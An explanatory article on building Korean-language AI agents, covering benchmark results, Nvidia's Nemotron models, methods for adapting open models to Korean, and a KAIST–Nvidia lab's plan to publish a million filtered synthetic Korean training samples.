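To use a tool, the model only writes the tool's name and the values to give it, and the control program runs it. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, or when the control program reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

### A vaccination booking, step by step

Suppose in early October a woman in Seoul asks an agent to book a free flu shot for her 72-year-old mother at the district's public health center (*bogeonso*). The tools and dates below are invented, but the rules resemble the real ones. In recent years the government has opened free shots to people over 75 first and to those in their early seventies a few days later.

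1. The context starts with the goal, the agent's instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The model writes a plan: check that the mother qualifies, find a time, confirm it with the daughter and book it.
3. The model calls an eligibility service with the mother's year of birth.
4. The observation comes back: people aged 70 to 74 can get a free shot from 20 October.
5. The model requests the health center's free appointments after that date and gets an empty list.
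6. The model revises the plan. Private clinics under contract with the government give the same free shot, so it searches for those, finds one nearby and asks the daughter whether a clinic would do.
7. She agrees, the agent makes the booking, and the model stops with a message giving the time and address.

A chatbot given the same request could only explain how to book, and might give last year's dates. A fixed automated workflow could make the booking by following steps in an order a programmer had chosen, but it would fail at step 5 if nobody had written a branch for a full health center. Workflows are cheaper and more predictable than agents, and may well be the better choice for a common task like this. Agents are more useful when nobody can list the possible paths beforehand.

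Companies use the word "agent" more loosely. Hugging Face's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics* (2026), a tutorial on using Nvidia's data, builds a "public health agent" by giving a Nemotron model the details of an invented Korean health worker and an instruction to speak politely. The code sends the model one question about when to get a flu shot and prints the reply. The program has no tools and no loop, so by the definition above it is a chatbot with a detailed prompt. The tutorial's example of a good reply says that free shots are available at a nearby health center. That is true for the mother in the example above, but most healthy adults under 65 have to pay, and an agent with an eligibility tool could check which applies to the user.

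### What "built for Korea" can mean

A system can handle Korean text poorly, get Korean manners wrong, or lack knowledge of Korea or connections to Korean services. These problems need different fixes, and more Korean training data helps with only some of them.

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer splits the text using a fixed vocabulary, which developers build by merging sequences that occur often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens while Korean words break into several pieces. Korean also attaches particles to nouns, so *bogeonso* ("health center") appears in forms such as *bogeonso-e* ("to the health center") and *bogeonso-eseo* ("at the health center"), each rarer than the bare noun.

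The extra tokens raise the price and slow the model down, since providers charge by the token and models generate one token at a time. They also fill up the context sooner, which matters for an agent that keeps adding observations to it. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it published a sample greeting that had taken 45 tokens in Korean and 27 in English with its previous tokenizer. The new tokenizer, with about twice the vocabulary, needed 27 in Korean and 24 in English, so the Korean version went from using 67% more tokens than the English to about 13% more. Nemotron's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 131,000, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026). That is between the two OpenAI tokenizers, though it doesn't show how many of the entries are Korean. To fix the problem, the developer has to change the vocabulary and then train the model on it, because new tokens start with untrained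 weights. A better prompt or more Korean text alone is not enough.

Politeness is harder to get right in Korean than in English because the grammar requires speakers to choose a level of politeness. Verb endings reflect the speaker's relationship to the listener, and a separate marker, *-si-*, shows respect for the person the sentence is about. In the booking example, the agent must be polite to the daughter and also use respectful forms when it mentions her mother. It should not use them for the appointment, though Korean shop and call-center staff often make that mistake with goods and bookings. One line in a prompt is probably enough to get polite endings from a good model. Keeping the right forms through a long conversation about several people depends more on training data, and text translated from English is a poor source because the original rarely indicates which forms to use.

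A model should know stable facts about Korean institutions and law from its training, such as that health centers exist and that contracted clinics offer the same shot. It should look up details that change, like this year's dates. Some facts fall in between, including how Korea counts age. In June 2023 the country adopted international age for most official purposes, replacing a traditional count that made people one or two years older. A model trained mostly on older text could get the mother's age wrong, but a sentence in the prompt would fix this.

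An agent's access to Korean services depends almost entirely on its tools and permissions. Many Korean websites ask users to prove their identity through a phone company's app, a Kakao or NAVER account, or a digital certificate. If a daughter asks her agent to book something for her mother, the agent could not complete this step for the mother, however good its Korean, so the mother might have to approve the booking on her own phone.

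Even services that are open to everyone can be awkward to use. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies the interfaces through which Korean public bodies offer data to software. An agent often has to look up a code in one service before it can use another, and some replies contain thousands of records over many pages. In one failed attempt, the agent answered from the first page alone. The researchers work at LG CNS, the LG group's IT services company. They note that data rules increasingly require public institutions to run open models on their own machines, so these institutions may not be able to use the strongest commercial models.

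### How well agents do on Korean tasks

Two benchmarks from 2026 give a fair idea of how well current agents handle Korean material. The first, *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), tests web research. For it, 17 people wrote questions about Korea whose answers are hard to find by searching but easy to check. Each question involves at least four steps or conditions and has one short answer. One question starts from item 29 of a mock university entrance exam held in June 2018. The agent has to identify the poet whose work appears there, find the poet's tenth collection and give the title of its thirteenth poem. The main set has 300 questions, and each agent could make up to ten searches per question.

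KOPA-Bench, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, tests how well agents use public services. Its 145 tasks cover traffic, finance, education, law, politics and local administration, and agents can choose from 2,318 functions connected to live services. Tasks require five function calls on average and as many as fourteen.

| Benchmark | Model | Country | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-BrowseComp | GPT-5.5 | US | 45.7% |
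| K-BrowseComp | GLM-5.1 | China | 30.7% |
| K-BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 30.0% |
| K-BrowseComp | Gemma-4-31B | US | 23.3% |
| K-BrowseComp | K-EXAONE | Korea | 10.3% |
| K-BrowseComp | A.X-4.0 | Korea | 5.3% |
| K-BrowseComp | HyperCLOVA X SEED Think | Korea | 2.3% |
| KOPA-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 46.6% |
| KOPA-Bench | Qwen3.5-27B | China | 44.8% |
| KOPA-Bench | GPT-5.1 | US | 37.1% |
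| KOPA-Bench | EXAONE-4.5-33B | Korea | 25.9% |

General models did best on both, and the Korean models got no visible benefit from being Korean. A fourth Korean model, Kakao's Kanana-2, produced so many malformed tool calls that Lee and colleagues could not score it. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and developers have released stronger ones since, so the top scores are probably higher by now.

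The web questions are puzzles, so the low scores don't mean that models fail at everyday Korean. Native speakers with a search engine and half an hour solved only 1 of a sample of 30, while GPT-5.5 solved 15. GPT-5.5 scores 84.4% on BrowseComp, the English-language test that inspired this one, but that figure comes from a different set-up, so Korean alone doesn't explain the gap between the two scores.

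Much of the difficulty seems unrelated to the Korean language. Lee and colleagues found that many agents failed even after finding useful Korean pages. Some settled on a plausible song or actor before checking every condition, and others followed each clue separately and never combined the results. A.X-4.0 made fewer than two searches on average before giving a wrong answer.

Small errors also compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each of five dependent steps right 86% of the time, it completes the whole task only 47% of the time (0.86⁵ ≈ 0.47). On KOPA-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 82% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, so it could do most of them but not reliably. It may have had a small advantage because the researchers also used it to check the tasks, correcting flagged ones until every task passed.

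How far the Korean models trail is less certain than the table suggests. Lee and colleagues repeated the test on 100 questions, replacing the original search engine, Perplexity, with Exa. Gemma scored 29% and K-EXAONE 12% with Perplexity. With Exa, they scored 17% and 15%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Part of Gemma's lead may have come from a search engine that suited it.

Other Korean tests don't settle the question. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026) tests whether web agents can compile complete lists instead of finding single answers. *KLEAR* (2026) tests eight models, including the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but on reasoning their way to an answer, which is closer to an exam than to an agent's work. Neither K-BrowseComp nor KOPA-Bench scores honorifics, and neither includes a Nemotron model, so they give no direct evidence about the models the lab plans to use.

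On this evidence, a user who can choose any model has little reason to prefer one made in Korea for agent work. Korea-specific work is easier to justify for small open models that an institution can run itself, because a modest amount of training can improve them substantially.

### The Nemotron models

Nvidia has replaced or extended much of the Nemotron family since it announced the lab in July. The main versions are:

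| Model | Date | Total weights | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 31.6 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Early 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 2026 | 30 billion | 3 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | October 2026 | 74 billion | 9 billion |

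Briski (2026) explained in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard* that Lightning is the successor to Nano. Lightning handles only text, while the new Super also takes images and video. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a version for local machines, and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes a much smaller one for fast conversation.

The figure of one trillion weights that press reports sometimes give is for Nemotron 4, which Nvidia was still developing in August, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026). On 1 December Nvidia announced that the first model in that family, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027, so the lab may have a newer model by the time it publishes its first data.

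The two columns of weights differ because Nemotron uses a mixture of experts. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through every weight. According to Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), each expert layer in Ultra has 512 small networks, called experts, and a router that runs only the 22 it scores highest for each token. Ultra therefore needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model with as many weights. This design doesn't save memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. At 16 bits per weight, Ultra takes up about 1.1 terabytes and needs several of even the largest GPUs. Super at 4 bits takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on one.

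Nemotron also combines two ways of handling earlier text. In an attention layer, the model compares each new token with all the tokens before it, so it has to store data about each one, and the work grows with the length of the text. A Mamba layer keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, which takes less memory and computation but can lose details. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a design made mostly of Mamba and expert layers, with a few attention layers to pick out exact details from far back. This suits agents, whose contexts grow at every step. Ultra can take in a million tokens, but it is less accurate at that length. Before post-training, its score on a test of finding and using information in a text fell from 95% at 64,000 tokens to 77% at a million.

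Nvidia trained Ultra in stages. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token on 20 trillion tokens of text, with the best material saved for the last quarter. A short additional stage trained it to handle very long texts. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate examples of good work, including about 370,000 recorded sessions of agents using a computer's command line and 21,700 sessions of agents searching, opening and quoting web pages. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and software checks the results. Nvidia also trained more than ten specialist models and used them to teach Ultra by comparing their predictions with its own, token by token.

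Korean is one of the eleven languages other than English in Ultra's pretraining data, but it had a smaller role later in training. Nvidia translated its safety examples, which teach the model how to respond to harmful requests, into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese, but not Korean. Ultra may still behave safely in Korean, because safety training often carries over between languages, but a team adapting it for Korean users would need to test this.

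Nvidia releases more than most developers of open models. For Ultra, it published the weights at three stages (after pretraining, after all training, and in a compressed form), along with training recipes, datasets and practice environments for reinforcement learning. The weights from after pretraining are the most useful for adapting the model to another language, because it is easier to redo the later training than to undo it. The report lists particular datasets, so the full 20 trillion tokens may not all be available to download.

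The licence depends on the model. Nvidia's download page lists Lightning under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models. The first version of that licence let people use, change and sell the material if they kept the notices, and it set no conditions on what the model produces. Nvidia released earlier Nemotron models under its own licence, so a team should check the terms for the exact model it downloads. The same page lists six languages for Lightning. Since Lightning was trained on part of Ultra's pretraining mixture, at least half of the languages in that mixture must be missing from the list, and having Korean in the training data does not guarantee that a model will handle Korean well.

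### Adapting an open model to Korean

The first method is continued pretraining, in which a team keeps training the released weights with next-token prediction on text in the new language. This can make the model worse at what it knew before, so teams mix in some of the old data.

Nvidia used this method for Indian languages in Nemotron 3.5 Super. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a run of 100 billion tokens, 10% in Indian languages and 90% from the earlier mixture. Scores rose by 5 to 10 percentage points on five Indian-language tests and did not fall in the English categories Nvidia tested. By the earlier rule of thumb for training compute, a Korean run of the same size would take about 5,000 H100-hours, or perhaps a few times that in practice.

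The Korean gains would probably be smaller. Nemotron's pretraining already included some Korean. Four of Nvidia's five tests were translated from English, which may favor a model trained largely on translated text. Jie reported that Kim, the lab's head, listed reliance on translation among the weaknesses of existing Korean datasets.

The same Nvidia report shows that one training stage can easily damage what a model learned in another. After extra training on software engineering, Super scored only 33.5 on a test with a million tokens of text. Nvidia needed another 9 billion tokens of training to raise the score to 81. A Korean team would need to retest earlier skills, including tool use, after each stage.

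Fine-tuning, the second method, uses far less data. The team shows the model examples of the behavior it wants, such as a polite Korean reply or a correct series of tool calls. Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many teams use low-rank adaptation, one of the options that Nvidia (2026) recommends for Super. The original table of weights W stays fixed, and training adjusts only two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

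W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the team trains 131,000 weights instead, less than 1% as many. This method works well for teaching a model style and format, but less well for teaching it a language it barely knows.

Jupiter-N, a version of Nemotron 3 Super for Britain and Wales, is a useful precedent for a smaller language. Of the about 712 million tokens in its training mixture, 596 million came from recorded command-line sessions, used to train agent skills, and only about 46 million came from Welsh chat, legislation and parliamentary proceedings.

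The third method is reinforcement learning, and the LG CNS project is a well-documented Korean case. It used Qwen3.5, a Chinese family of open models, because the aim was a small agent for public institutions. There seems to be no report yet on a Korean adaptation of Nemotron.

Kim and colleagues first created 1,781 practice tasks with known answers. They used a language model to predict which of the 2,318 functions could supply inputs to others, for instance where one service returns a code that another requires. Their software then tested these links on the live services and dropped the ones that kept failing. It built chains of calls from the remaining links, and a language model wrote a Korean question for each chain. When a service returned many records, the software continued the chain separately for up to five of them or narrowed down a longer list, for example to the largest value.

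In training, the model made several attempts at each task and got a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the average of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The software then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing, so the tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard.

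Reinforcement learning raised the 9-billion-weight model's score on KOPA-Bench from 32.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.8% scored by a model three times its size without this training. The 4-billion-weight model improved from 17.6% to 30.9%. To separate the effect of the data from the effect of the method, the researchers also fine-tuned the smaller model on worked solutions to the same tasks, and it reached 27.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the tasks rather than the training method. The reinforcement learning ran on eight H100 GPUs, which a single professor's group could afford.

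The same team built the benchmark and the training tasks around the same set of functions, which favors the trained models. But on 31 tasks from services left out of the training data, the smaller model improved at least as much as it did overall, and both models improved on a separate test of tool use in long conversations. The better model still failed more than half of the tasks, which makes it too unreliable to book vaccinations without supervision.

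### Language data first, agents later

The lab plans to start with general Korean-language data and then move on to industry-specific datasets and agents, EconoTimes reported in November. Kim's reason is that Korea has datasets for evaluating models in Korean but is short of good material for training them.

This order makes sense for teaching Korean. An agent that chooses the wrong speech level or misreads a notice from a health center will do badly whatever tools it has, and every later project could reuse the data. It is a less direct route to good agents, because the failures that Lee and colleagues describe came mostly from losing track of a task, and the LG CNS team got its gains from fewer than 2,000 tasks with working tools and checkable answers. A million ordinary documents or dialogues would do little for those skills, but a dataset that included records of agents using Korean services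 could improve both their Korean and their ability to complete tasks. Kim has described documents that the lab will generate and filter, but does not appear to have given a date for the industry datasets or the agents.

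## The plan to publish a million Korean training samples

The lab's first dataset will be synthetic. A language model will write the text, and researchers will choose what to keep. Hyunwoo Kim set out the plan on 10 November 2026 in a group interview at Nvidia's office in Seoul. The lab aims to publish at least one million Korean training samples in 2027, along with its training methods. Anyone will be able to use the data, according to *엔비디아·카이스트, 내년 한국어 AI 합성 데이터 100만건 공개* (김, 2026) in the newspaper Etoday.

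Kim compared Korean AI to a forest where government support had made the trees (the models) grow, but people had paid less attention to the soil (the data). The lab therefore does not plan to train its own foundation model, since better data could improve many developers' models at once. Jie reported that Kim also warned that the first million samples would not be enough to close the gap with English and Chinese. Kim does not appear to have said how long each sample will be, or how many will be documents rather than dialogues.

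### Is Korea short of training text?

Kim's main evidence is mC4, a multilingual collection of web pages that Google released in 2020. By Kim's figures, it has 3.93 billion English documents and 24 million Korean ones, a ratio of about 164 to 1. A million more Korean documents would lower the ratio to 157 to 1. Kim calls Korean a "mid-resource language", with far less text than English or Chinese but far more than Kurdish.

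mC4 is an old yardstick. FineWeb2, which Hugging Face released in late 2024, has roughly 60 million Korean documents. English collections have grown too, so the imbalance remains.

Kim said that the Korean models write often reads like a translation. English, for example, needs the pronouns in "she said she would call her mother", but a Korean speaker would usually leave them out. A model trained on translated text tends to include them, producing grammatical sentences that few Koreans would write.

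Kim also said that Korea has datasets for evaluating models but lacks good ones for training them. Kim knows the evaluation side well, as one of the 31 authors of KLUE, a Korean test suite from 2021. A release from the week before the briefing fits the claim. The Korea Electronics Technology Institute, a public research institute, published four Korean datasets on 3 November, as 주 (2026) reported in *KETI, 한국어 AI 키우고 진단하는 데이터셋 4종 공개*. Three are for testing:

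- 15,293 conversations about shopping for clothes, to test how well a model follows a customer's mood and requests
- 1,002 questions that check whether a model invents facts about text and images
- 13,552 harmful or sensitive remarks, with 71,395 possible replies

Only the fourth is mainly for developing models. It has 115.6 hours of filmed conversation between pairs of people, with 286 speakers in all.

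Some open training data exists. The National Institute of Korean Language offers Korean text and speech with translations into Vietnamese, Thai, Russian and other languages. The Korean is the original, so it should be free of translated phrasing. In January 2026, Elice Group put two Korean educational datasets, one of them a demo, on Hugging Face, according to Financial News' *Elice Group Releases Korean AI Training Datasets on Hugging Face* (2026).

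In August 2026, the science ministry released 29 datasets from the five state-backed foundation-model consortia, a much larger release that is harder to reconcile with Kim's diagnosis. Financial News' *Five K-LLM teams release AI training data for free* (2026) put the total at 1.56 trillion tokens. The startup Upstage contributed one trillion of these as pretraining text, along with 500,000 records for later training, mostly aimed at agents. SK Telecom provided reasoning problems in mathematics, science and law, and NC AI provided technical documents from factories.

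The ministry did not give a breakdown by language, so it is unclear how much of this is Korean text. NAVER Cloud's share is nearly three million videos with captions and spoken questions and answers, and LG's is more than 170,000 clips of housework. Public collections of Korean web pages hold far less than a trillion tokens, so much of Upstage's text is probably synthetic or in other languages.

The data is also less open than what Kim has promised. It is free to companies, researchers and students in South Korea, but some of it is available only in a secure online workspace, after a separate application. The law firm Shin & Kim's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026) advised users to check each dataset's terms on commercial use and redistribution.

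Kim's complaint about spending priorities is fairly well supported. For a new national AI project in 2027, the government plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and 800 billion won on training data, almost five times as much on chips as on data, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). But the data behind the August release cost the government only 15 billion won (about $10 million), so its data budget is growing very quickly. The cabinet also approved plans on 13 October to open more of the data from government projects, according to ZDNet Korea's 김.

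Korea now has large amounts of training data, but well-written Korean text that anyone can download and reuse seems scarce. A million good samples would help.

### From a name to a document

If a developer asks a model a million times for "a Korean blog post", it will keep writing about the same few subjects because it favors likely text. Developers therefore start each request from a different seed, a small piece of information that the model must build on. At the briefing, Kim described a process that starts with only a person's name.

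Kim has already used this approach in English. SODA, a dataset of about 1.5 million dialogues that Kim and colleagues published while Kim was a doctoral student, won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP 2023, a leading conference on language processing, according to a publication list at KAIST. The researchers built each dialogue in four steps:

1. They took an entry from a database of everyday common sense. One entry holds that a person who wants to move closer to a goal needs to take the first step.
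2. They gave the person a name, Madeleine, and turned the entry into two plain sentences.
3. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, expanded the sentences into a very short story, in which a coach encourages Madeleine.
4. The model worked out who was speaking with Madeleine, here the coach, and wrote their conversation.

The intermediate story gives the conversation a setting and a reason to happen. The researchers generated about 2.2 million dialogues and kept 69% of them. They dropped those with repeated text, too few or too many turns, more than two speakers, or non-human speakers, and screened for unsafe content. Human raters preferred SODA's dialogues to those in two datasets written by people. Kim and colleagues then trained a chatbot on SODA, and raters sometimes preferred its replies to the human-written ones.

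SODA is good evidence that Kim can run a project of this size. It is weaker evidence that the method will work in Korean, because GPT-3.5 already wrote fluent English and the seeds came from an English database. If those seeds were translated, the samples would put people with Korean names in American situations.

Korean samples also need more detailed seeds. Suppose the model has to write a phone call between a courier and a 72-year-old woman in Mokpo who has missed a parcel. The verb endings depend on the courier's age and whether the two have met, so a seed with only her name would not give enough information. One possible source of richer seeds is Nvidia's earlier set of invented Korean personas.

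### How the filters work

"Generating the data itself isn't the problem," Kim said at the briefing, adding that filtering and selection take much more effort. The lab plans to refine its documents for accuracy and diversity and to remove duplicates. It has not published its filters, but other developers' methods indicate what they might look like.

A program can first apply simple rules to reject documents that stop mid-sentence, switch into English or contradict the age in their seed. A second model can check each factual claim against a trusted source. A judge model can score each document's style, and the developer discards those that score below a threshold.

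A judge model accepts some flawed documents and rejects some sound ones. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 documents have a serious flaw, and the judge rejects 80% of the flawed documents and 10% of the sound ones. The developer keeps 40 flawed documents and 720 sound ones, so about 5% of the final dataset is flawed, or about 53,000 of a million samples. If the judge rejects only 30% of the flawed documents, the share rises to 16%.

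The second case is a real risk when the same model writes and judges. A model that writes translated-sounding Korean will often give it a good score, because the model assigns that kind of Korean a high probability. Native speakers have to check samples of the judge's decisions, which is probably most of the work. At two minutes per document, one person working full time would need about 17 years to read all million documents and about two months to read 1% of them.

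Exact duplicates are easy to find, but near-duplicates are harder because a million documents form about 500 billion pairs. A common solution is MinHash, which cuts each document into overlapping strings of, say, five words. The similarity J of two documents is the number of strings they share divided by the number of distinct strings across both. A hash function turns each string into a number that looks random, and MinHash keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is exactly J.

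The software repeats this with 100 hash functions and sorts the results into 20 groups of five. It compares two documents closely only if all five numbers match in at least one group, which happens with probability

P = 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

When J is 0.8, P is over 99.9%. When J is 0.3, P is about 5%, so the software skips most of the pairs not worth checking.

Removing duplicates should be quick for the lab. SK Telecom used Nvidia's data-cleaning software to remove them from about 10 terabytes of pretraining text, and GPUs cut the work from two or three weeks to about three days (한, 2026, *韓 독파모 개발사 한자리에…"K-AI 경쟁력 높이려면 기술 협력 필수*). A million documents would come to perhaps five gigabytes, a two-thousandth as much.

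MinHash misses stories that are repeated in different words, which are common in synthetic text. To find them, developers use a model that turns each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then remove documents whose lists are too similar.

The diversity filter has to cover the whole collection, because a single document cannot be diverse. Developers group the documents by subject and style, limit the size of each group, and generate more to fill gaps. For example, if half of the dialogues take place in Seoul offices, the next round of seeds should come from other places and jobs.

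The accuracy filter can undo some of this work. A judge model trained on little Jeju dialect or teenage slang may mark both as errors, and the dataset would lose some of its most useful Korean. Developers can set a lower threshold for unusual text, but more real errors will get through.

### When synthetic text helps and when it harms

The best-known danger is model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation trains on the output of the last. Rare material disappears first. Suppose a dialect word appears in one of every thousand documents, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly generates a thousand new ones. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), in which case it would be missing from the next model's training data.

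Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed the effect in *Nature* by repeatedly fine-tuning a small language model on its own output, and its predictions of real text got steadily worse. But the main experiments replaced most or all of the original text in every round, which developers seldom do.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers keep the old data and add to it. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could calculate the answer. If E is the error from the first round of training, replacing the data each time gives an error of nE after n rounds. Adding to the data gives at most

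E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds about 1.65E. After ten rounds, that is ten times the original error in one case and at most 1.55 times in the other. Their experiments with small language models showed the same pattern.

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob and colleagues proved, again for simple models, that even when the real data is kept, one synthetic item in a thousand can set a limit beyond which more data stops helping. The result assumes that the synthetic items are of lower quality than the real ones. Giving them less weight in training does not generally remove the limit unless that weight shrinks almost to zero. A companion study by Feng, Dohmatob and others found that selecting the synthetic data can prevent the damage, even if the program that selects it is imperfect. Kim's emphasis on filtering fits these results.

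Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of English text for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Training only on web pages rephrased by a model worked no better than training on ordinary web pages. But with a mix of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text, the larger runs reached the same quality five to ten times faster than with ordinary text alone. Training only on synthetic "textbooks" gave clearly worse results on many kinds of text.

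There is also direct evidence from Korean. Another group at KAIST trained KORMo (2025), an open model with 10.8 billion weights, from scratch on English and Korean text. About 69% of the Korean text was synthetic. Training remained stable, and the model performed about as well as other open multilingual models of the time. The LG CNS project, which trained its models on synthetic tasks, also succeeded.

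Kim's lab plans to generate its data once and publish it for others to mix with their own, which is close to the safer conditions in these studies. Collapse over many generations is therefore a minor worry for this release, but inherited flaws are a greater one. The lab will use Nemotron in its research, and if Nemotron also writes the samples, any model trained on them may copy its phrasing and its gaps in knowledge about Korea. If every Korean developer used the same million samples, their models would all inherit the same flaws.

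The lab is also researching how to get more out of existing Korean data, which could reduce this risk. A model that rewrites a real Korean article as a dialogue or a set of questions can take its facts from the article instead of inventing them, as it must when it starts from only a name.

### How much text is a million samples?

Samples vary widely in length. SODA's dialogues average about 120 tokens, while a record of an agent's work can run to tens of thousands. If samples average 1,000 tokens, a million of them would contain one billion tokens. The table compares that total with the sizes of other collections.

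| Collection | Tokens | One billion tokens as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining | 20 trillion | 0.005% |
| Korean government release, August 2026 | 1.56 trillion | 0.06% |
| Nvidia's extra training for Indian languages | 100 billion | 1% |
| Jupiter-N's training mixture | 712 million | 140% |

The lab's plan looks larger when measured in records. A million samples would be almost 3% of the 35.44 million records in the government's release, and twice the number in Upstage's dataset for later training.

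Generating the text would take very little computing. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per second on each GPU, a billion tokens would take about 139 GPU-hours and cost around $700 at $5 an hour. Even if the lab threw away nine of every ten documents, it would need about 1,400 GPU-hours, roughly 0.01 percent of the computing it expects each year. Writing and checking several drafts of each document could take ten times as many GPU-hours, which the lab could still easily manage.

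Computing power cannot be the reason the lab has limited its target to a million samples, since its expected allotment could generate a billion. The low target makes sense only if checking quality is the slow part, as Kim says. The number of samples will also be a poor measure of how much work the lab has done, because almost any group with a few GPUs could publish a million unfiltered Korean documents within days.

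### Where a small dataset can matter

A billion tokens would have almost no effect on a model in pretraining, which uses trillions. They could matter much more in fine-tuning, because the model can already use the language and training only has to change which replies it is likely to give.

Careful selection can make a small set of reasoning examples nearly as useful for training as a much larger one. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 problems with worked solutions from a stronger model, selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and fine-tuned an open model on them. The model scored 50% on a 30-question mathematics contest. It scored 53% when trained on all 59,000 examples instead, and 37% when trained on 1,000 random ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the contest is short.

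The result depends on what the model knew beforehand. Its pretraining had included a lot of mathematics, and the 1,000 examples mostly taught it to reason at length. Similarly, a small Korean dataset could teach a model to keep its speech levels consistent, drop unnecessary pronouns or write a proper complaint to a district office, if it already reads Korean well. Like Kim, LG AI Research is concentrating on the quality of its fine-tuning data, according to 한.

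The lab's data could also help near the end of pretraining, when developers often train a model on their best text, as Nvidia did with Nemotron 3 Ultra. The samples would make up only one percent of a 100-billion-token run, but a developer could repeat them several times or give them more weight.

A million samples cannot replace the broad range of text from which a model learns a language, and they are probably too few to train the new word pieces that a better Korean tokenizer would need. They cannot supply facts that neither the seed nor the generating model contains. A model with no information about a fishing cooperative in Wando will only generate plausible but made-up details, and fine-tuning on these may train other models to do the same.

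### How to tell whether it worked

The lab could publish a million samples on time without making any difference to Korean AI. Download counts, such as the roughly 140,000 Kim cited for Nvidia's persona dataset, show interest in a dataset but not its effect.

A better test is to train the same model twice, once with the lab's data and once with an equal amount of ordinary Korean text, and compare the two on Korean tasks that neither has seen. Without the ordinary text, any improvement might come simply from training on more Korean. Training a third model on samples the lab had rejected would show whether the filtering was worth the effort.

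The researchers would have to remove any sample that resembles a test question. They should also include tests that people wrote in Korean and ask native speakers to compare replies without knowing which model produced them.

If two models each score around 50% on a 300-question test, a gap of less than about eight percentage points between them could easily be due to chance. The lab could reduce this uncertainty by using several thousand questions and repeating each training run.

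The lab could run the comparison dozens of times for less than $20,000, since training a model of 30 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 125 H100-hours by the rule of thumb for training compute. If the lab published the results with the samples, other developers could judge whether to add the samples to their own training data without running the tests themselves.

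## How accurate Nvidia's earlier synthetic Korean dataset is

In April 2026, three months before announcing the lab, Nvidia released Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a dataset of invented Korean adults. Each has an age, a job, a home district and several personas, or short descriptions of the person's life. Hyunwoo Kim mentioned it at the November briefing as an earlier Nvidia project. The dataset gives some idea of what the lab's own data might be like, and outside researchers have compared it with official statistics.

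The seven million personas Nvidia advertises describe one million synthetic people. Each person has six descriptions covering work, family, sport, the arts, travel and food, plus an overall summary. An expanded version, *Nemotron-Personas-Korea-Extended*, adds descriptions of money and health and a longer summary, which brings the count to ten million personas for the same number of people.

Kim appears to have led the work. Nvidia lists twelve authors, starting with a Hyunwoo Kim and including Yejin Choi, with whom the lab's head worked at Nvidia. KAIST has another Hyunwoo Kim, who uses the middle initial J, but it lists that Kim's past jobs as being at Korea University and Amazon, not Nvidia. The first author is therefore almost certainly the lab's head, who is describing their own project when they cite the dataset's success.

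### From official tables to written people

Nvidia builds its persona datasets for different countries in the same four steps, as Meyer and Corneil explain in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*:

1. A program draws scores for five personality traits, such as extraversion, and turns each score into a sentence.
2. A probabilistic model draws the person's basic facts, including sex, age, province, education, marital status and job.
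3. A language model reads all this and writes about the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies.
4. A language model uses those notes to write the personas.

Nvidia used Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 31 billion weights, as the language model for Korea. The facts came mainly from the national statistics service, KOSIS. Nvidia also used the Supreme Court's records of names, health checkup data from the national insurer and a survey of eating habits. NAVER Cloud contributed further data, which is private.

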